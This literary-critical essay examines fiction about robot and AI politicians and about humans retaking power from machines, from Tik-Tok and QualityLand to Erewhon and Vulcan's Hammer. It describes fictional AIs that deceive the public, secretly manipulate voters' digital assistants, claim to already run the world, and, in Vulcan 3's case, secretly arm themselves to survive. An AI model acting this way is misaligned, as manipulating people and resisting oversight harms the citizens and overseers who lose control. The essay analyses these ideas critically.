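Part of Tik-Tok's fortune comes from the privatization of health care. Grumbooks' *Tik-Tok* (2008) describes patients who run out of money and end up on the street in the middle of their treatment. Tik-Tok wants to hurt as many people as possible, and this business lets him do it legally and at a profit. His competitors presumably treat patients much as he does, though only for the money, so an inspector could not tell from the companies' accounts which owner was the murderer.

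In public, Tik-Tok is a mild-mannered artist who campaigns for robot rights. He sets fire to an old woman's house and rescues her from it, which makes him a national hero. The government gives robots the same rights as humans, and Tik-Tok becomes a candidate for vice president of the United States. The Constitution requires a vice president to be eligible for the presidency, and therefore to be a "natural born Citizen," and it might be hard to argue that a robot qualifies.

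The party's professionals know about Tik-Tok's past but discount it. A reader on the novel's Goodreads page quotes a campaign adviser who assures Tik-Tok that a dirty past is quite normal these days. The adviser explains that voters know this, but are so hardened or so desperate that they shut their eyes and look for the criminal least likely to cause the White House any trouble.

Shortly before the election, a video comes out showing Tik-Tok killing an old man he used to play chess with. Tik-Tok goes to prison and writes his autobiography, which is the novel. The public finds it so moving that he is released and renominated.

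From the Heart of Europe and Grumbooks say that he then becomes vice president, while SuperSummary stops at the renewed nomination. Early on, Tik-Tok tells his readers that "you almost made me Vice President, how about that?" The "almost" makes sense if he wrote the line in prison, when he thought he had lost. In the same sentence he confesses to murdering a blind child and building death factories in Latin America, so the people who want him back on the ticket had been told about his crimes.

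Tik-Tok's popularity never depended on evidence of his good character, so evidence against him does it no lasting damage. People knew him first as a painter, then as a rescuer, and now as an author. The adviser was right about the voters, though he may have judged them too kindly in thinking they would have to ignore the truth deliberately.

### A just cause with a murderer in charge

Tik-Tok's campaign for robot rights is a deception, but the wrongs it describes are real. The Goodreads reader who quotes the adviser also infers three rules from how people in the novel treat robots. A robot may not play itself in a film, so a human in costume takes the part. It may earn only for its owner. It has no name until a buyer gives it one.

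American slavery had versions of all three. White performers blackened their faces to play slaves in minstrel shows, and owners often renamed the people they bought. When the young Frederick Douglass worked in the Baltimore shipyards, he had to hand his wages to his master every week. The critic who hires Tik-Tok likewise pays the robot's owners.

Tik-Tok has also had a series of terrible owners. At the home of the Culpeppers, a rich and eccentric family, he falls in love with a robot named Gumdrop, and the family's son secretly films the couple to humiliate them. The Culpeppers go bankrupt and sell him. Many slaves lost their families this way, when an owner died or fell into debt and creditors sold whatever they could. A later owner, Judge Juggernaut, enjoys abusing robots. By the time Tik-Tok reaches the suburbs, he has also worked for a fanatical preacher and for a mad doctor whose surgical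 robot killed a priest on the operating table.

He therefore has every reason to hate people, but revenge does not quite explain the murders. The blind girl has done nothing to him. He says he only wants to know what it is like to do evil, and he goes about it like a researcher working through a list.

Antick Musings' *Tik-Tok by John Sladek* (2023) says that Tik-Tok's circuits have failed. Grumbooks and Grayman14 give his own theory, that the circuits never worked and people tricked robots into believing in them. If only his circuits have failed, the manufacturer could test the other robots and recall any that were dangerous. If he is right, every robot in the country could kill its owner, and those that don't are decent by choice, or at least by conviction, as most people are. Owners would then have much more to fear, but the robots would also have a much better claim to equal rights than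 machines physically unable to misbehave.

In public, Tik-Tok says that robots are harmless and good instead of making that argument. Harmlessness is a poor basis for rights, since people don't have to prove they are harmless before they may own property or vote. It would also make the video of the chess player's murder fatal to the robots' case, whereas if robots deserved equality because they think and suffer, the video would show only that one robot belonged in prison. The weaker argument suits Tik-Tok better because it discourages people from suspecting him.

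Tik-Tok's campaign for robot rights gets the law changed, even though he is a fraud using it as cover. Helena Glory sincerely wanted to free the robots in *R.U.R.* and got nowhere. The new rights are no less useful to the other robots because of Tik-Tok's motives. Equality also makes him answerable for what he does, as legal personhood did for Lem's washing machines, and the government soon locks him up.

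### Does the comparison with slavery work?

Reviewers who dislike the novel often single out its treatment of race. From the Heart of Europe finds the analogies with slavery and racism "not terribly well drawn." On Goodreads, one reader says Sladek hammers the point, and a Norwegian reader says the parallel works very well at first but the comedy then blunts it, because a vengeful robot takes over the story. Another complains that Sladek borrowed the premise of Richard Wright's *Native Son* (1940), in which Bigger Thomas, a young Black man in Chicago, kills a white woman, and made the hero a robot. This reader thinks the story has no point because Tik-Tok keeps changing from a madman to an avenger to a product of his environment.

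If "Tik-Tok" is about American slavery, its plot seems to take the slaveholders' side, which is a more serious problem than inconsistency. Defenders of slavery claimed that Black people would murder whites if nobody controlled them. After Nat Turner, a preacher, led a slave revolt in Virginia in 1831, the state barred all Black people, enslaved or free, from preaching because Turner had been a preacher. Sladek's slave escapes control and murders people, as the slaveholders predicted.

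Antick Musings defends the book, arguing that Sladek takes seriously what it means to own a being that can think, and that the people in his America were casually murderous before Tik-Tok was, toward one another as well as toward robots. The violence wasn't universal only because the robots were disarmed. Grumbooks adds that the most frightening thing about the book is that we sympathize with the killer. Tik-Tok learned cruelty from his owners and is simply more efficient at it.

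The defense works better for the society in the book than for its hero. The scenes of sale and abuse are convincing as scenes about property, because the law can make anyone property, whatever his character. Tik-Tok is a poor stand-in for a rebel slave because he wants to find out how wicked he can be, not to be free. The comparison with *Native Son* doesn't fit him very well either. Bigger first kills in a panic, while trying to keep his victim quiet so that nobody will find him in her bedroom, whereas Tik-Tok kills calmly and by choice.

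But the slaveholders' argument also required generalizing from a single killer to everyone like him, and Sladek does not do this. The other robots in the book gain equal rights without starting a massacre. Tik-Tok treats abandoned robots kindly and dedicates his memoir partly to "All decent, law-abiding robots everywhere." He may mean this as a sneer, but he still acknowledges that such robots exist.

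### A candidate who knows the answers

Kling, a German satirist and songwriter, sets his novel in a country that has renamed itself on the advice of consultants. According to RPZ Heilsbronn's *Station 4 Qualityland*, the country's founders first thought of "Equality Land" but decided against equality. The law allows people to describe the country only in superlatives. Children take as their surname the job that their father (for boys) or mother (for girls) held when they were conceived, so the hero is called Peter Jobless. A company rates everyone from 2 to 99, so that even the lowest-ranked people believe somebody is below them and even the highest-ranked see room for improvement. People rated below 10 are known as the Useless.

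Kling introduces the country's politics through Martyn, a dim member of parliament whose main job is to give guided tours to schoolgirls. Rich families use parliament as they once used monasteries, to get rid of surplus sons. The parties dropped words such as "social," "Christian," "green" and "democratic" from their names when the country renamed itself. When a girl asks why fewer and fewer people vote, Martyn replies that the government has solved the problem by no longer publishing the turnout. Politicians are privately debating whether to keep the election results secret too.

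The president is dying, and her doctors have calculated that she has exactly 64 days left, so the election will be held in 64 days. The favorite is Conrad Cook, the defense minister, who used to be a television chef and whose face is on chocolate bars and jars of sausages. In parliament he defends selling weapons to the enemy. He says that the factories provide jobs, and that if the country's soldiers must be shot, it is better that they be shot with quality weapons. When a heckler reminds him that he promised to limit these exports, he replies that he never said where he would set the limit.

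In *QualityLand*, the two main parties usually announce before an election that they will govern together afterward. This time the leader of the Progress Party refuses, gives up his own candidacy and calls a handsome, athletic man to the front. A girl in the visitors' gallery is already whispering about his looks when the hall learns that the man, John of Us, is an android, and falls silent. BookBrowse notes that he looks like Bill Pullman, who played a heroic president in *Independence Day*, so someone in the party evidently knew that he would need more than good policies.

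*Ian Mond Reviews Qualityland by Marc-Uwe Kling* (2020) reports that John would end the ranking of people by their profiles and ban companies from feeding harvested private information to their algorithms. He also proposes to redistribute wealth. A review on Goodreads' *Qualityland* page says that he supports a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

With the basic income, the waiter who serves Peter in the opening chapter could refuse such a job. Most restaurants employ human waiters because they work for tips alone, while androids spill the drinks and have to be bought and maintained. If waiters could turn down those terms, restaurants might have to pay wages, or they might decide that androids were worth the money.

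John expects to win because he can calculate which policies would be most useful to society. He plans to rely on what he calls "the unforced force of the better argument." The phrase comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who used it to describe an ideal discussion in which everyone may speak, nobody can threaten anyone, and people change their minds only because they hear better reasons.

John can calculate what a tax would do to each person's income, but his plan doesn't establish how much a poor family's gain matters compared with a rich family's loss. People who accept all his figures can still disagree about that, and one purpose of an election is to settle it. In practice, the plan runs into trouble for a simpler reason. If most people would gain from redistribution and everyone voted for their own interests, John would win easily, even if nobody cared about society as a whole.

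### Why honesty costs John votes

John's rich supporters begin to have doubts when they notice what his policies would cost them. The people who would benefit don't notice, because they take no interest in politics and ask their digital assistants whom to vote for. Somebody points out that John cannot win without the Useless, and that he cannot persuade them with reason.

Goodman (2023) quotes a debate from *QualityLand* in which John argues that nationalism and religious fundamentalism both appeal to lonely people by offering them a false community that veils social injustice. Cook calls this a lie and promises to ban every kind of veil when he is president. His reply makes no sense, but it is short and gives his supporters somebody to dislike. John could answer it only with another explanation. Cook can also say whatever he likes, while John always tells the truth, to the despair of his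 handler and his party.

Cook's other material is cruder. He declares that nobody in the world is less racist than he is, then calls the people of one region lazy, those of another criminals and those of a third terrorists. Kling's book came out in September 2017, in the first year of Donald Trump's presidency, and German readers easily made the comparison. Kling does give Cook's voters something to be angry about. Peter's neighborhood has become too dangerous for better-quality self-driving cars because gangs of unemployed young people hack them for fun, wiping their sense of direction and leaving them to wander the world as "zombie cars." Unlike the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in England in the 1810s in the hope of saving their jobs, the gangs have no jobs to protect.

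Many people also fear machines. At a musical about Hitler, an android dressed as the dictator collects tickets and tells Peter and his girlfriend, Sandra, that androids have taken over every key position and will soon seize power. Sandra is frightened until he says he was joking. But a moment later she cheerfully returns his "Sieg Heil," not recognizing the fascist slogan, because he has told her it is how people used to say hello. The government has replaced history lessons with lessons about the future, in which technology will solve everything.

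The digital assistants in "QualityLand" could in effect become voters. Peter calls his "Nobody" because he often feels that nobody listens to him, and the name is a pun because the assistant does listen. It chooses his restaurants, finds his friends and makes other decisions for him. If Peter asked it how to vote, it would decide that too.

Kling shows how such advice might come about. On the way into the musical, the assistant Nobody calls Hitler and Eva Braun "controversial historical figures" and says there are many opinions. Sandra's assistant, which belongs to a rival company, replies that fascism is a crime, not an opinion, and suspects Nobody of not wanting to lose advertisers on the far right. Both assistants know much more history than their owners. But if the suspicion is correct, an advertiser can influence what Nobody tells millions of people about a candidate without those people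 knowing.

Peter's story, which takes up most of the book, shows what happens when the system is wrong about someone. An online store sends customers whatever its algorithm thinks they want, without waiting for an order. It sends Peter a pink dolphin-shaped vibrator and refuses to take it back because, it says, the algorithm doesn't make mistakes. The system has probably confused him with somebody else. Peter can recognize the mistake because he has received a product he doesn't want. If Nobody were equally wrong about his politics, Peter would vote for the wrong candidate without any such product to reveal the error.

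John had hoped to win with the better argument, but he eventually finds a way around the problem. According to BookBrowse, he cannot lie but can manipulate the algorithms to his advantage. A rule against lying covers only what he says, and he can influence a voter's assistant without saying anything to the voter. The loophole resembles the one Byerley apparently used when he punched the heckler.

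One can argue in John's defense that the algorithms were never neutral, since companies already shape them for profit, and that he at least wants to help the people he is influencing. This is a fair answer to Cook or the store, but a weaker one to the Useless, who would get a good president the way Peter got his dolphin, because a system they cannot inspect had worked out what they wanted.

The Border Mail's *hailing from a land of superlatives* calls John a "black box politician" because nobody around him can tell how many moves ahead he is, or whether he is ahead at all. His honesty doesn't help much, since people can ask him only about things they have thought of. Genesereth's (2021) spoof news story, *Computer Elected Governor of California*, imagines a winner that is easier to examine, a computer named Corpus Legis that beats its human opponents. Genesereth uses the story to compare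 machine learning with systems that reason from explicit knowledge. Such systems can, in principle, show which rule led to which decision.

Critics disagree about whether the election plot succeeds. Queensland Reviewers Collective's *QualityLand by Marc-Uwe Kling* finds it mildly amusing and says it does little with the comedy of a race between a human and an android. The Border Mail's reviewer thinks it is the most interesting part of the book but complains that it sputters out. John belongs to the system and has mastered it, so he could have shown whether it was worth saving, but the reviewer thinks he never does. The reviewer has a point, because Kling makes John so much better than Cook that we worry about whether he can win and seldom ask whether he should.

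Peter raises that question in a conversation with an old man who remembers the country before it was QualityLand. According to Mond's summary, they conclude that even a benevolent superintelligence would make people redundant. If John governed as well as he promised, voters would have less and less reason to overrule him, and less practice doing so.

People in the sequel don't seem to be benefiting from a wise android's government. In the blurb on Digitalcourage's *Qualityland 2.0* page, a woman named Aisha Doctor wonders what became of John, how to solve the climate crisis, and why the defense algorithms have started a third world war. TIB's *Lesung*, the record of a public reading, adds that a trillionaire now wants to be president.

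### A box in a baseball cap

The voters are harder to please in *The Candidate*, a very short story by the British science writer Brian Clegg, published in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. They are computer programmers, and an AI named Halle is running for president of their union, the Code Cutters Association. She appears on television as a glowing green box in a cap that says "Make Coding Great Again."

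Halle has a good case. She can handle ten calls and meetings at once, and she would know when an employer's figures were false. She says the best programmers needn't worry, because she could never equal their creativity, but managers should. A union spokesman, Adam Selene, replies that electing her would be like electing a toaster to lead a catering union. He cannot imagine a machine representing him, much as people in *Tik-Tok* cannot imagine that a toaster would hurt them.

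He also has a better objection. His father was a programmer in the early 1980s, when a British company sold a program called The Last One, which was supposed to write software from a description so that a business could fire its programmers. The program was real, and its name was a claim that no one would need to write another. In the story, it flopped because it took five minutes to produce a hundred lines. Selene thinks Halle is its descendant, and he wants evidence that she isn't a trick by management to put his members out of work.

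Tik-Tok's admirers want a hero, while Cook's admirers want someone to blame. Selene is also afraid, but his fear leads him to ask who will gain if the machine wins, which is a better question than anyone asks Tik-Tok or John. He also says what would change his mind. The founder of the company that built Halle offers to open her up to any analysis the members want, and Selene agrees to see what can be done.

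Then he leaves, the studio lights go down, and the news anchor, who is an android, mentions that she has to recharge her batteries. The founder seems to be a machine too, because Halle sends him a grin over Bluetooth. Selene was the only human in the conversation, and the other two have been wondering whether he was also an AI. A computer uses the same name to pass as a human politician in Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966).

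In private, Halle says that AIs already run the world and cannot understand why humans struggle when it is for their own good. Her examples are financial trading and online advertising, which don't quite prove her claim, because a program can make most of the trades in a market while people still own the money and decide what the program is for. But Halle believes it, and she probably wouldn't have said so in front of Selene.

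The machines have politics of their own. Humanoid AIs have been marching and chanting "Box is Best", and Halle explains that they feel second-class. She thinks the anchor is right to worry about her job, since television news is dying, but says humanoids will always be needed for work that requires moving around.

The analysis might show that Halle honestly intends to protect the programmers' jobs, and she may well. Even then, Selene would have asked his questions on a program anchored by a machine and accepted an offer from a founder who was probably also a machine. He only thought to ask for evidence about the candidate, not about anyone else in the room.

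## Machine power taken back: Butler, Mitchell, Dick and Pike

The programmers in "The Candidate" can still refuse to elect Halle, but people who already live under a machine, or expect to, need another way out. In five works published between 1872 and 2024, that way out is a civil war, a glass of bourbon, an alien attack, a bomb or a union vote. The humans in these works can't count on the machines to step aside out of kindness, as Pohl's robot candidate did.

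### The country that smashed its machines

The narrator of Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* crosses a mountain range in search of sheep country and finds a nation that punishes people for being ill and treats criminals as patients. His watch horrifies the officials who search him, and they put it in a museum among pieces of steam engines and clocks that their ancestors broke up centuries earlier. He later learns that a professor of hypothetics, the study of things that have not happened and probably never will, once wrote a treatise that convinced the country that machines would supplant the human race.

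"The Book of the Machines" fills three chapters. The first, in NZETC's *Erewhon*, an online edition from the country where Butler farmed sheep, lays out most of the professor's case, and the next adds the point about reproduction:

1. The earth was once a hot ball with a cooling crust, and an observer would have sworn that nothing conscious could come of it. Consciousness came anyway. Another kind of mind may follow, as different from ours as an animal's is from a vegetable's.
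2. Nobody can say where consciousness begins. A fly-eating plant closes on a fly but ignores a drop of rain, and a potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots up the wall to the window. If this is only mechanical, human thought may be the work of very small levers.
3. Either machines already have the germs of consciousness, or conscious beings descended from things that had none. In both cases conscious machines could descend from the present ones.
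4. Machines reproduce, although they need people to help them. Red clover needs bumblebees, and nobody says that clover cannot reproduce.
5. Machines have made enormous strides in a thousand years, while animals and plants have barely changed.
6. People should therefore destroy the most advanced machines now, even though these are harmless.

The first five steps show at most that conscious machines are possible. They don't show the last step, that such machines would rule, because people could presumably stop improving them once they looked dangerous. The professor replies that competition keeps anyone from stopping alone, since a person who turns down a better machine loses out to a rival who buys it. He adds that many people already spend their lives tending machines. He expects the change to be so gradual that "our bondage will steal upon us noiselessly," with people and machines never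 quarreling badly enough to fight. He therefore wants people to fight the machines while they can still win.

He admits that the human race would die out in six weeks without any tools or clothing, so the country has to keep some machines. Steam power has also let the population grow, so taking it away suddenly would be like doubling the number of people without growing any more food.

Some of his contemporaries would rather have let the machines take over, because they thought people would be as comfortable under machines as horses and dogs are under people. Asimov's Machines later impose roughly this arrangement. The professor calls such a future dishonorable, an objection that would stand even if the machines were excellent masters.

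The Erewhonians decide to scrap every invention of the previous 271 years. They settle on this figure after years of arguing over a mangle, a device for pressing laundry, which the cutoff narrowly bans. In the full novel, available from Project Gutenberg, the narrator hears that a civil war between machinists and anti-machinists then halved the population. The anti-machinists won, after the Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion insisted that they use every modern weapon and invent some new ones.

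The war was about as destructive as the professor had predicted, since a country that suddenly has twice as many people as it can feed is likely to lose half of them. It kept power in human hands, and Butler shows how the Erewhonians use that power. They treat illness as a crime, and inventing a machine is as serious an offense as catching typhus. One of their judges sentences a man to hard labor for life because he has tuberculosis.

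### Whom Butler was mocking

Some of the first reviewers thought the treatise was aimed at Charles Darwin. On this reading it is a reductio ad absurdum of evolution, since if mind can develop from matter, our masters can develop from steam engines. Butler denied this in the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon, or Over the Range*. He said he greatly admired Darwin and was surprised that no reviewer had guessed which book such a misuse of analogy was most likely to be aimed at. He did not name the book there, but he had already told Darwin in a letter that he meant *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Bishop Joseph Butler defends Christianity by comparing it with the course of nature. The bishop argues, for example, that since worms turn into flies, people may well survive death. The professor reasons in much the same way when he calls an eggshell a machine because, like an egg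 cup, it holds an egg.

Butler had reasons to be polite to Darwin, so his denial that he meant the machine chapters as an attack is not conclusive. But from 1879 he attacked Darwin openly in print, and he could then have claimed the chapters as an early attack if they had been one.

In a preface written about thirty years after the book, Butler traced it to "Darwin among the Machines," an article he published in a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863 under the name Cellarius. The article calls for a war to the death against machines, but Butler told Darwin that he had first worked up the idea for fun. Soon after the article appeared, he wrote a second one that took a different view of machines. He said this view led him to a theory that he still believed to be sound.

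In the novel, a rival Erewhonian author makes the second case. He says machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies. A spade, for example, extends the forearm. Destroying machines would then be a kind of amputation. It would also be a mistake to ask whether people or machines will rule, because power belongs to the people who own the most limbs. A rich man who can hire a private train has a much larger body than his coachman. This argument loses in Erewhon, though Butler later took it seriously.

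Readers who dislike evolution can reject the professor's first step, and even those who accept it can reject his analogies, but others conclude that he was right. *The Book of Machines*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, reprints the chapters and expresses amazement that such discussions appeared less than fifteen years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Fineman (1999) had earlier posted the treatise's last chapter to an email list in *The Book of the Machines (Butler)*.

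Butler was probably mocking the Erewhonians. A clever argument that they cannot refute leads them into a ruinous war, and they then use a washerwoman's mangle to decide how far to carry its conclusion. The argument could still be right, since foolish people can do terrible things in response to a sound warning, and the professor's point about competition is stronger than his point about potatoes.

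### A statesman with a clockwork brain

In Mitchell's *The Ablest Man in the World*, a New Yorker uses a bottle of Kentucky bourbon to take power back from a machine. The *New York Sun* published the story anonymously in May 1879.

Fisher, an American tourist in Baden in 1878, knows no science, but the resort's visitor list calls him "Doctor Professor" because he wears spectacles and the official who compiles it likes to give Americans titles. When a young Russian diplomat, Baron Savitch, falls ill, the hotel porter takes Fisher for a doctor and drags him to the baron's bedside. Fisher gives the baron half a tumbler of whiskey. The pain stops, but the baron turns white, clutches his head and orders Fisher to unscrew the top of it. Under the baron's skullcap is a dome of polished silver. Fisher has just begun to turn it when the baron's physician, Dr. Rapperschwyll, bursts in and throws him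 out.

Fisher gets the secret by bluffing. He finds Rapperschwyll at the top of a ruined tower, kicks away the ladder and hints that he has seen what is under the dome. Rapperschwyll, a former watchmaker, then explains that he improved on Charles Babbage's calculating machine until it could take in facts and produce conclusions that were always true. He had also noticed that geniuses are only slightly superior to other people. Napoleon had overrun Europe by being a little abler than the men around him, he reasoned, so a mind that surpassed Napoleon's by a similar margin could rule the world.

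Rapperschwyll took an eleven-year-old boy named Stepan from a Moscow institution, cut out his brain and put the machine in its place. About twenty years later, Stepan is Baron Savitch. He has forty million rubles and great influence over the Czar, and Rapperschwyll expects him to be master of the world within ten years. SF Encyclopedia's *Mitchell, Edward Page* describes Savitch as in effect a cyborg.

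Fisher has promised to keep quiet for as long as Savitch exists. Two months later, in Paris, Baron Savitch begins courting Bella Ward, who is engaged to Fisher's best friend. An hour before the Americans leave for home, Fisher offers Savitch the rest of the bourbon. Savitch's doctor has forbidden him wine, and he remembers what happened last time, but Miss Ward says he surely won't refuse to wish them bon voyage. Although his reasoning is infallible, Savitch drinks it so as not to be rude.

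When Savitch collapses, Fisher locks the bedroom door, unscrews the dome, tears out the machine and wraps it in newspaper. He puts the dome back on, tells a servant there is no cause for alarm, and catches his train. At sea he drops the parcel overboard. When Miss Ward asks what he has been doing, he replies that he has been "preserving the liberties of two continents" by throwing the baron into the Atlantic, but she thinks he is joking.

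### What right had Fisher?

There is a case for Fisher stopping Savitch. Only Fisher and Rapperschwyll know what Savitch is, and Rapperschwyll wants Savitch to rule the world. Russia has no national elections that could stop Savitch, and he will be harder to stop every year. Savitch also holds his position by hiding what he is, as Byerley probably does in Asimov's "Evidence."

But Savitch has done only what the human diplomats of 1878 would have done. He schemes for Russia as Bismarck did for Germany, and the Czar was an autocrat before Savitch arrived. Fisher decides that cogwheels must have replaced Savitch's moral sense, but never asks him a question that might test this. Savitch has been friendly to Fisher, even though Fisher could ruin him with one letter to a newspaper.

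Fisher could have taken the milder course of breaking his promise and telling people the truth, which would have let the Czar's court decide whether it wanted advice from a machine. Instead he carefully keeps his word to Rapperschwyll and destroys the man whom the promise protected. He compares himself to Brutus, but that comparison should have worried him, because Caesar's murder led to more civil war and then to rule by emperors.

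Fisher's timing also weakens his case. He has known for months that the liberties of the world are in danger, and he had planned to escape the problem by going overseas. He acts only after he sees Savitch holding Miss Ward's hand. He thinks, "Marry a Machine!" and considers his duty to society only in the next paragraph.

Fisher's guilt depends on what Savitch was. If Savitch was a person, Fisher probably killed him. If he was a machine, Fisher destroyed the property of the man who built it, and a court could argue about that for as long as the one in "How-2." Rapperschwyll believed that a body could live without a brain, so Fisher may also have left a man breathing on the bed with no mind. Before the operation, Stepan could at least enjoy the sun. Rapperschwyll, who says he cut into the boy as freely as he would have a dog, did the first and worst wrong in the story, and Fisher never thinks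 about Stepan. As the parcel sinks, Fisher believes he hears a despairing cry, but it may have come from a gull.

Fisher can do all this in a few minutes because there is just one machine and no one else has learned to rely on it. He may not have ended the threat, though, because Rapperschwyll, who is away in Switzerland at his mother's deathbed, still knows how to build another. Rapperschwyll had said he would die when Savitch did, but Fisher sails without finding out whether he has.

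Fisher may also have overestimated the danger. Savitch goes to the Congress of Berlin, where people expect him to outwit every statesman in Europe. Mitchell's newspaper readers would have remembered that at the real congress, in the summer of 1878, Russia had to give up much of what it had just won from Turkey. Either Savitch made a mistake or his reputation was partly gossip, which is possible because Fisher learned about his career from a Polish countess who collects scandal.

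### The president's stand-by

Philip K. Dick's "Stand-By", published in *Amazing Stories* in October 1963, is set in a United States whose president is a giant computer, Unicephalon 40-D. A human stand-by is supposed to take over if the computer fails, but it never has. The stand-by, Max Fischer, spells his surname the way the Baden hotel spelled Fisher's, but he has none of Fisher's initiative. According to Science Fiction Ruminations' *Short Story Reviews* (2024), one earlier stand-by passed the time collecting old car magazines, and another made a rubber-band ball so large that it is now in the Smithsonian.

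The stand-by's job belongs to the Government Civil Servants' Union. When the old stand-by dies, the union appoints Fischer, an obese man with a weak heart who spends his days in front of the television. He tries to get out of it, but the union assures him that he will have nothing to do. Then aliens invade the solar system and knock out the computer, and Fischer becomes president and commander in chief.

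Fischer takes to the presidency quickly. He dismisses the cabinet and the advisers and fills important posts with relatives, including his cousin Leon Lait, who becomes attorney general. His one opponent is Jim-Jam Briskin, a red-wigged television "news clown" with billions of viewers. According to The World Dick Made's *Stand-By*, Briskin says that Fischer cannot legally be president because nobody elected him, then demands an election and announces that he is running. According to Philip K. Dick Fans, Briskin knows he would win. Fischer is about to send the FBI to silence him when the computer comes back, takes over the war and ends the contest.

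Power changes hands twice in the story, and no human decides on either change. Aliens remove the computer, though not to help Americans, and the computer later restores itself. Briskin's argument against Fischer is good, but it applies equally to Unicephalon, which does not seem to have won an election either. When Unicephalon returns, Americans regain a competent commander in the middle of a war but lose the only election that anyone in the story has proposed.

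Science Fiction Ruminations, which rates the story poorly, reads it mainly as Dick's attack on unions for promoting the least worthy people and being undemocratic by nature. Unions had been prominent in American news. The two largest federations merged in 1955, amid warnings of a danger to the public, and a Senate committee held televised hearings on union corruption between 1957 and 1960. A reader commenting on the review attributes the satire to Dick's broader distrust of institutions.

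The broader reading fits the plot better. Fischer is a bad president partly because of how the union chose him, but the union had no reason to choose anyone better, since the job involved so little work that the last man had collected magazines. If the computer had failed every few years, people would have insisted on a stand-by who could govern. "Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the same problem in factories and cockpits. The more reliable an automatic system is, the less practice its human operators get, yet they have to take over when the work is hardest. Fischer likewise faces an alien invasion on his first day in office.

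According to the same review, the quarrel between Fischer and Briskin offers some hope, since it might eventually bring democracy back. In Dick's sequel, *What'll We Do With Ragland Park?*, however, Fischer is president again and Briskin is in jail.

### The serious version

Dick had already treated the same subject seriously in his novel *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960). After a nuclear war, the world's nations have handed major decisions to a computer, Vulcan 3, because they think a machine without emotions will not start another. Human directors carry out its policies. Only one of them, Jason Dill, may feed it information, and he has been hiding from it the existence of the Healers, a popular movement against rule by machine. He does this on the advice of Vulcan 2, an older computer that suspects its successor has developed a will to survive.

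Vulcan 3 notices the gaps in its information, works out that someone is lying and secretly builds flying weapons. One of the directors, William Barris, changes sides and joins Father Fields, the leader of the Healers. The rebels fight their way into the fortress and blow up the computer.

At the end Barris realizes that Fields spent years as a repairman for Vulcan 2, and concludes that the older computer inspired the Healers in order to destroy its replacement. He complains that the two machines used people as pieces in their own game. Butler's professor had similarly predicted that machines would fight one another forever and would need people to do the fighting.

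The humans still come out of *Vulcan's Hammer* much better than those in "Stand-By," partly because of where the two plots stop. Barris and Fields show the bravery the plot requires of them, and the novel ends soon after the explosion, before either has to appoint an attorney general or face a rival with a television show, as Fischer does. Dick shows Fischer using power but never taking it from anyone. Vulcan 3 also murders people, so anyone who attacks it looks like a liberator, whereas Unicephalon is not known to do anything worse than call citizens "comrades."

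There is also a better reason to trust Barris. Vulcan 3 sets policy, but human directors run whole regions of the world for it, so some people still know how to govern when the computer is gone. Unicephalon's America keeps one human in reserve, but he has a hobby rather than experience of governing. But Barris and his colleagues gained their experience by enforcing a computer's orders on people who had no say in them, and many of those people had joined the Healers to be rid of the directors too.

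### An agreement with an expiry date

Tom R. Pike's "The Compromise," a novelette in the September/October 2024 issue of *Analog*, is about a peaceful way to change the terms between people and machines. The voters are delegates of Union Rabochikh ("Rabochikh" is Russian for "of workers"), which represents both humans and AIs, not the general public. According to reader reviews on Goodreads' *Analog Science Fiction & Fact, September/October 2024* (2024), an agreement restricting the AIs, or "instances," is about to expire, and some members on both sides want to let it lapse. One reader expects war if these separatists win. The narrator is an AI and one of the leaders.

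Short SF Reviews quotes a passage in which a character named Sayid defends the Compromise. When companies first developed advanced AI, millions of people lost their jobs, often with nothing to fall back on. Nobody regulated the AIs, and their owners used them for "scams, scandals, and scabs" (strikebreakers). Many angry people were tempted by fascism, and governments still had nuclear weapons. Sayid calls the agreement a miracle because conflict was the most likely outcome. The Compromise also reserves art for humans.

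The AIs complain that they are indentured laborers and that they may not make art. They could add that the owners committed most of the abuses Sayid lists, yet the Compromise restricts the AIs. The nuclear stockpiles that made the early days so dangerous also no longer exist.

Sayid shows that the Compromise was wise when the two sides made it, but not that the same terms are right for people and AIs who have since worked together in one union. His opponents' argument also has a gap, because ending the Compromise would not by itself free anyone from indenture and would leave both sides without protection. The delegates could keep the Compromise and change its worst terms, for example by paying the AIs properly and letting them paint. Human artists would lose by this, because they would have to compete with AI painters that never sleep.

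One Goodreads reader compares the narrator's outlook to that of the Industrial Workers of the World, an American union founded in 1905 to organize all workers regardless of trade. The narrator also calls its opponents fascists, which makes it harder to give the separatists a fair hearing. Short SF Reviews sympathizes with the message but finds that the story only slightly extends today's debate about AI. Bickerdike, in *Analog, September/October 2024*, recommends it as timely and well considered. Wise (2025), in *Analog*, draws attention to whose work people value, and how. The ban on art hurts most in this respect because it implies that the work the AIs are free to do is the work nobody else wanted.

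In Ryan Hunke's "Bad Cop, No Donut," from the same issue of *Analog*, AIs have already won the vote, but the Philadelphia police still hunt for synthetic workers without papers. One such worker survives a raid on a bakery because an officer decides not to act.

An expiry date gives both sides in Pike's story a regular chance to change the terms without killing anyone. Its weakness is that each side's bargaining power depends on how well it could manage without the other. Suppose AIs do 30 percent of the necessary work when the delegates first vote and 70 percent when they vote again. If the AIs walked out at the first vote, people would face a hard year. By the second vote, people might starve without the AIs, so they would have to accept almost any terms the AIs offered. An agreement like this protects people only if it ensures that they can still manage on their own for a while.

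### The price of waiting

| Work | Who acts | How | At what cost | Who governs next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Erewhon* | A nation that a professor has persuaded | Scraps 271 years of inventions | Half the population | People who jail the sick |
| "The Ablest Man in the World" | One tourist, in secret | Removes a clockwork brain | Savitch, whatever he was | The Czar, as before |
| "Stand-By" | Alien invaders | Disable the computer | A war, with Fischer in command | Fischer, then the computer |
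| *Vulcan's Hammer* | Rebels and a director who joins them | Blow up the computer | Open warfare | The victors |
| "The Compromise" | Delegates of human and AI workers | Vote on the limits | Probably war, if the separatists win | Depends on the vote |

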